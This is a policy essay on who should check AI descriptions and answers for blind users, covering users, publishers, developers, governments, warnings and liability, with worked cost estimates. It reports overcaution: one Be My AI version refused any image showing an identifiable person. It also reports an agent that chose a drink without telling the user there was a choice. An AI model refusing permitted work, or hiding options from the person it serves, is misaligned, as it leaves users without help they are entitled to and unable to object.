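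## Who should do the checking?

A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer usually breaks no WCAG criterion, so we can't use WCAG to decide who should have caught it. *Empowering or Excluding* (Silverman, Baguhn and colleagues, 2025), which drew on the opinions of 32 experts, emphasised that AI developers, businesses that use AI, disabled people and policymakers share responsibility for making AI inclusive. But when four parties share a job, each can expect another to do it. Disability organisations have made demands of all these groups except disabled people, often of several at once.

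### The user

The National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation, opposes protecting blind people by limiting what AI may describe. In its *2024 Resolutions*, members urged Congress to let AI describe scenes, documents and images "without undue restrictions". They argued that because most people can see and the world is full of visual information, blind people need access to that information to be equal. Hanuschock and Silverman similarly recommend that developers not censor descriptions without the user's consent.

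Users also know what is at stake. Suppose an app reads 950 of 1,000 labels correctly. Someone choosing soup gains 950 answers and loses little from the 50 errors, but a single error may harm someone measuring out warfarin. The developer gives both people the same app and often can't tell them apart. Some users also have good reasons not to ask another person. Participants interviewed by Dey and colleagues valued keeping personal matters private.

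The main objection is that users can't judge a risk they can't detect. Hong and Kacorri's participants missed half the errors even when looking for them.

Defenders of user choice can reply that a right to rely on AI doesn't create a duty to find its mistakes, just as choosing to board a train doesn't oblige passengers to inspect the brakes. Silverman and colleagues want users to have more control over AI tools and developers to provide ways to confirm the output. They give blind users of image descriptions as an example of people who may struggle to tell whether an answer is accurate.

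### The publisher

Whoever publishes a picture or document has the original, knows its purpose and can correct a mistake once for everyone. Silverman and colleagues recommend that organisations use AI, where appropriate, to make documents and software accessible before release, instead of leaving users to do it with their own AI tools, but not to replace human accessibility experts and testers. SmarterArticles (2026) similarly argues in *When Help Makes Things Up* that the problem is less the tools than the temptation to use them in place of accessible design.

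Suppose a publisher needs 5 minutes to check one AI-written description against the picture, and a reader needs 3 minutes to investigate it by other means.

| Blind readers | Publisher checks once | Every reader checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 50 hours |

A check by the publisher saves time if two or more readers would otherwise check the description themselves. Most readers wouldn't, but even if only ten of the 1,000 did, they would spend half an hour in total. Their checks would also be less reliable than the publisher's. If the description were wrong and all 1,000 readers checked it, catching errors at the rate Hong and Kacorri measured, they would spend 50 hours in total and about 510 of them would still believe it.

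The publisher doesn't pay for those 50 hours, which is an argument for a legal duty. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) condemned the delay of the US rule for state and local government websites and demanded that the rule take effect immediately.

Publishers can object that they have too many images. At 5 minutes each, 100,000 product photos would take a shop more than 8,300 hours, over four years of full-time work for one person, and blind visitors might never come across many of them. The shop could have AI draft the descriptions and people check the important ones first, such as those for allergy information and pictures that serve as links. The European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations, has a similar rule for its own staff. Its *EDF Policy on the use of AI* tells them to use AI only to assist human expertise, never to replace it.

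The calculation fails for a photo of someone's own pill bottle, because the photo has no publisher and only one person will hear the description. It also fails for a summary that a chatbot writes for one customer. A bank, for example, can check its own statements, but not every summary that customers' chatbots make of them.

### The AI developer

The National Federation of the Blind's 2026 resolution on AI coding tools extends the case for checking once. Members demanded that companies train their models to produce only accessible code by default, using WCAG 2.2 AA as the standard for web content. One decision by an AI developer could then improve every website built with its tool. Hanuschock and Silverman ask developers of image description tools for better accuracy, so that blind people get correct, detailed descriptions of the pictures they take.

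Developers can also measure error rates that individual users can't. Someone who uses an app to read one label a day hears 365 answers a year. If 1% are wrong, that person gets three or four wrong answers and may notice two, which is too few to tell the app from one that errs twice as often. A developer who tests both apps on 10,000 photos with known contents would find about 100 errors with the first and 200 with the second. The developer could then sort the errors by cause, such as blur or language, and retrain the model or make it decline to answer more often.

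Outside researchers can do some of the checking too, as Garg and colleagues did when they measured error rates. But outside researchers rarely have records of what people ask at home, and developers may replace a model before the results come out.

Even an AI with a low average error rate can misread the bottle in a user's hand. Developers can reduce this problem by treating risky questions differently. Dey and colleagues propose a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, and Silverman and colleagues want chatbots to express uncertainty and refer people to human help when they can't answer accurately.

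Some demands on developers are for binding rules, but these mostly concern access, so an app could meet them and still misread a dose. The European Disability Forum (2023) called for mandatory accessibility requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk level under the EU's then-proposed AI Act. Dey and colleagues want enforceable minimum standards for accessibility and data handling.

### Public bodies and human services

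Governments can pay for what publishers and developers have little commercial reason to provide. The Nepal Association of the Blind made this case in a resolution it submitted to the 2025 assembly of the World Blind Union (2025), the international federation of blind people's organisations. The association called on governments to fund personal assistance and enforce WCAG 2.2. It also encouraged investment in text recognition for different scripts, speech in local languages and "responsible AI tools designed for accessibility".

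Some US states already fund human help. Alabama and Colorado offer Aira's interpreters to all residents, according to Zero Project's *On-demand, remote visual interpreting for the blind and low-vision community*. Government Technology's *Colorado Incorporates Digital ASL Access at Workforce Centers* reports that Colorado adopted the service in 2023. MeriTalk SLG's *Colorado Looks to Improve Accessibility of State Locations and Digital Services* describes sessions of up to 30 minutes at state locations.

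Giving 10,000 people one three-minute check a month would cost about $470,000 a year at Aira's lowest consumer price of $1.30 a minute. A state could probably negotiate a lower price, but a later government could cut the service. Utah State University offered Aira to students and staff through a one-year pilot, according to its *Visual Interpreting Service Comes to USU Through IDRPP*. The free minutes in Aira's Build AI programme also depend on staffing.

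Services can help more users with the same funding by having people check AI descriptions instead of describing everything themselves. A user quoted in AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer* reported that Aira's interpreters confirmed or corrected a description in around 30 seconds. If that is typical, an interpreter could do 120 checks in an hour, compared with 20 three-minute calls.

Public bodies also have to check whether publishers and employers meet their responsibilities. A blind employee can't usually choose different software from the rest of the office. The National Federation of the Blind complains that nobody monitors the accessibility of internal workplace systems, and that the US agency handling job discrimination complaints lacks the expertise and procedures to investigate them. The federation's members want the agency to set WCAG-based standards, deadlines for repairs and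 penalties. The European Disability Forum wants accessible ways to complain about AI, including collective complaints, so that one person doesn't have to prove a fault that affects thousands.

### Does a warning shift responsibility?

Be My Eyes added restrictions on Be My AI to its terms in early 2026. Under the *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree not to rely on Be My AI for "medical issues like reading a prescription dosage" or to find out whether food contains something they are allergic to. They must check the accuracy of its answers, including by asking a person, and they waive all legal claims for harm the answers cause.

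The advice is sensible for anyone with a better way to read the label. But the company also says that none of its services are intended for medical use and advises users not to share health information. So a user who follows all this advice can't rely on the AI for a dose, shouldn't show the bottle to a volunteer, and has to find someone else to read it.

Be My Eyes is more encouraging in its Apple App Store listing, which promotes Be My AI for "a wide variety of situations". Aira's *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service* also sets limits, ruling out financial information and outdoor navigation in a trial of an AI visual assistant.

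A warning that an AI may be wrong is useful even to someone with no other way to check, because they can decide to wait. But a warning can also make people bear the loss if something goes wrong, which is fair only if they could have acted on the warning. Someone who lives with a sighted person can have a dose checked in a minute, while someone alone at night with two identical bottles has to trust the AI or skip a dose. The warning doesn't make the AI more accurate or give that person another way to read the label.

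Dropping warnings would be no better. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who thinks removing medical disclaimers makes people worry less about hallucinations and use chatbots more. Hanuschock and Silverman also want developers to set realistic expectations so that people don't rely too heavily on AI for medical information.

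The case for holding users responsible after a warning is stronger when they also have a practical way to check the AI's description, such as Aira's option to ask an interpreter to verify it. If a developer warns people not to use its app to read medicine labels but offers no other way to read them, some people will use the app for that anyway, so the developer still has a duty to reduce the errors it can foresee.

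### Would strict duties drive useful tools away?

Blind people could lose a tool they depend on if a company decides that the legal risk is too high. A resolution by the National Federation of the Blind cites a case of too much caution, in which one version of Be My AI refused to describe any image that contained an identifiable feature of a person, including the person taking the picture. The Federation called it useless until the problem was fixed. The case shows that restrictions can ruin a tool. But this restriction concerned people's identities, and the resolution doesn't attribute it to a law, so the case doesn't show that a duty of accuracy would make companies withdraw a tool.

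The risk depends on the kind of duty. Suppose an app answers a million questions about medicines a year and gets 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. If 100 of those errors cause $10,000 of harm each, the total is $1 million, or $1 per question. A company that had to pay for every injury might stop its free app from answering these questions.

A duty to measure and publish error rates would cost far less. Checking 10,000 test answers at 5 minutes each takes about 833 hours. At $30 an hour, that is about $25,000, or 2.5 cents per question for a company that answers a million questions a year and runs the check annually. A large company could afford this, but the cost might end a free NVDA add-on written by one person, so the duty should depend on the size of the developer.

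Such a duty would also have to count refusals. Otherwise a company could lower its error rate by refusing every question about medicines, which is the outcome the Federation fears. Duties on publishers carry less of this risk, because a city that corrects its own documents doesn't give AI companies a reason to withdraw their apps.

### A public PDF

Suppose a city publishes a PDF that shows 12 May as the deadline for a benefit but has 21 May in its text layer. The city should do the checking because it has the original, and one correction would help everyone who uses a screen reader or a chatbot that reads stored text. Someone has to listen to the file or compare its extracted text with the page, because the page is correct and proofreading it alone would miss the error.

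Blind residents have no reason to doubt a plausible date, so relying on them to find the error would be unreasonable. If one of them does find it, the city needs to offer an accessible way to report it. Chatbot developers can add a second check by having the chatbot compare the text layer with an image of the page and tell the user when the two differ. That would help with documents whose publishers never check them, but it wouldn't excuse the city from checking its own.

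### A private label

When a user photographs a pill bottle, there is no publisher to check the AI's description, but the pharmacy printed the label and has a record of the prescription. In 2024 the National Federation of the Blind pressed for audible labels such as ScripTalk's, which use a radio tag on the bottle and a device that reads the information aloud. With these labels, the user doesn't need a camera or a vision-language model to get the information.

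Audible labels aren't available everywhere. The Federation reported that a US government programme for some veterans' families couldn't put the labels on medicines it sent free by post. Blind members who needed them had to use an ordinary pharmacy and make a 25% co-payment until they met a $3,000 deductible.

Food manufacturers could provide labels people can feel. In another resolution submitted to the World Blind Union's assembly, five Nordic associations urged manufacturers to put braille on products and packaging. A short braille label could distinguish tinned pears from peaches, but it would have little room for ingredients and would help only people who read braille.

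If a medicine has no tactile or audible label, responsibility for checking falls next to the AI developer. It should test the app on medicine labels, publish the results, and make the app abstain when it can't read the dose. The user then needs a person to ask, such as the pharmacist or an interpreter who is allowed to read medical information. Users should still decide whether to show their medicine to a stranger, but they can only choose to if the service exists and they can afford it.

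### An agent's purchase

When an agent buys something, nobody has all the information needed to check the order. The shop knows which products it sells, the user knows what they want, and the agent's developer controls which choices the user hears about. If an agent picks one of three equally cheap drinks without telling the user there was a choice, as in Peng and colleagues' study, the user can't object.

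The developer should be responsible for most of the checking before payment. The agent can compare the basket with the request, ask about anything the user left open, and read out the product, quantity and total price. The shop has to supply correct product details and accurate button names. The user then only has to approve an order they have heard in full, though like any shopper they can still be wrong about what they want.

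Passing the order to a human helper doesn't guarantee a better result. In the American Council of the Blind's *2026 Resolutions* (2026), members complain that staff on Amazon's Disability Access Line often couldn't describe products accurately, which led blind customers to buy the wrong things. The Council said about a year of talks with Amazon had produced no solution. It now wants a meeting by February 2027 to set measurable standards for the service.

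A wrong drink is easier to correct than a wrong dose, because the customer can usually return it. But returning it takes time, and the customer may first have to find out by ear that it's the wrong one. If the agent's record shows that it didn't follow the request, its developer should pay for the return.
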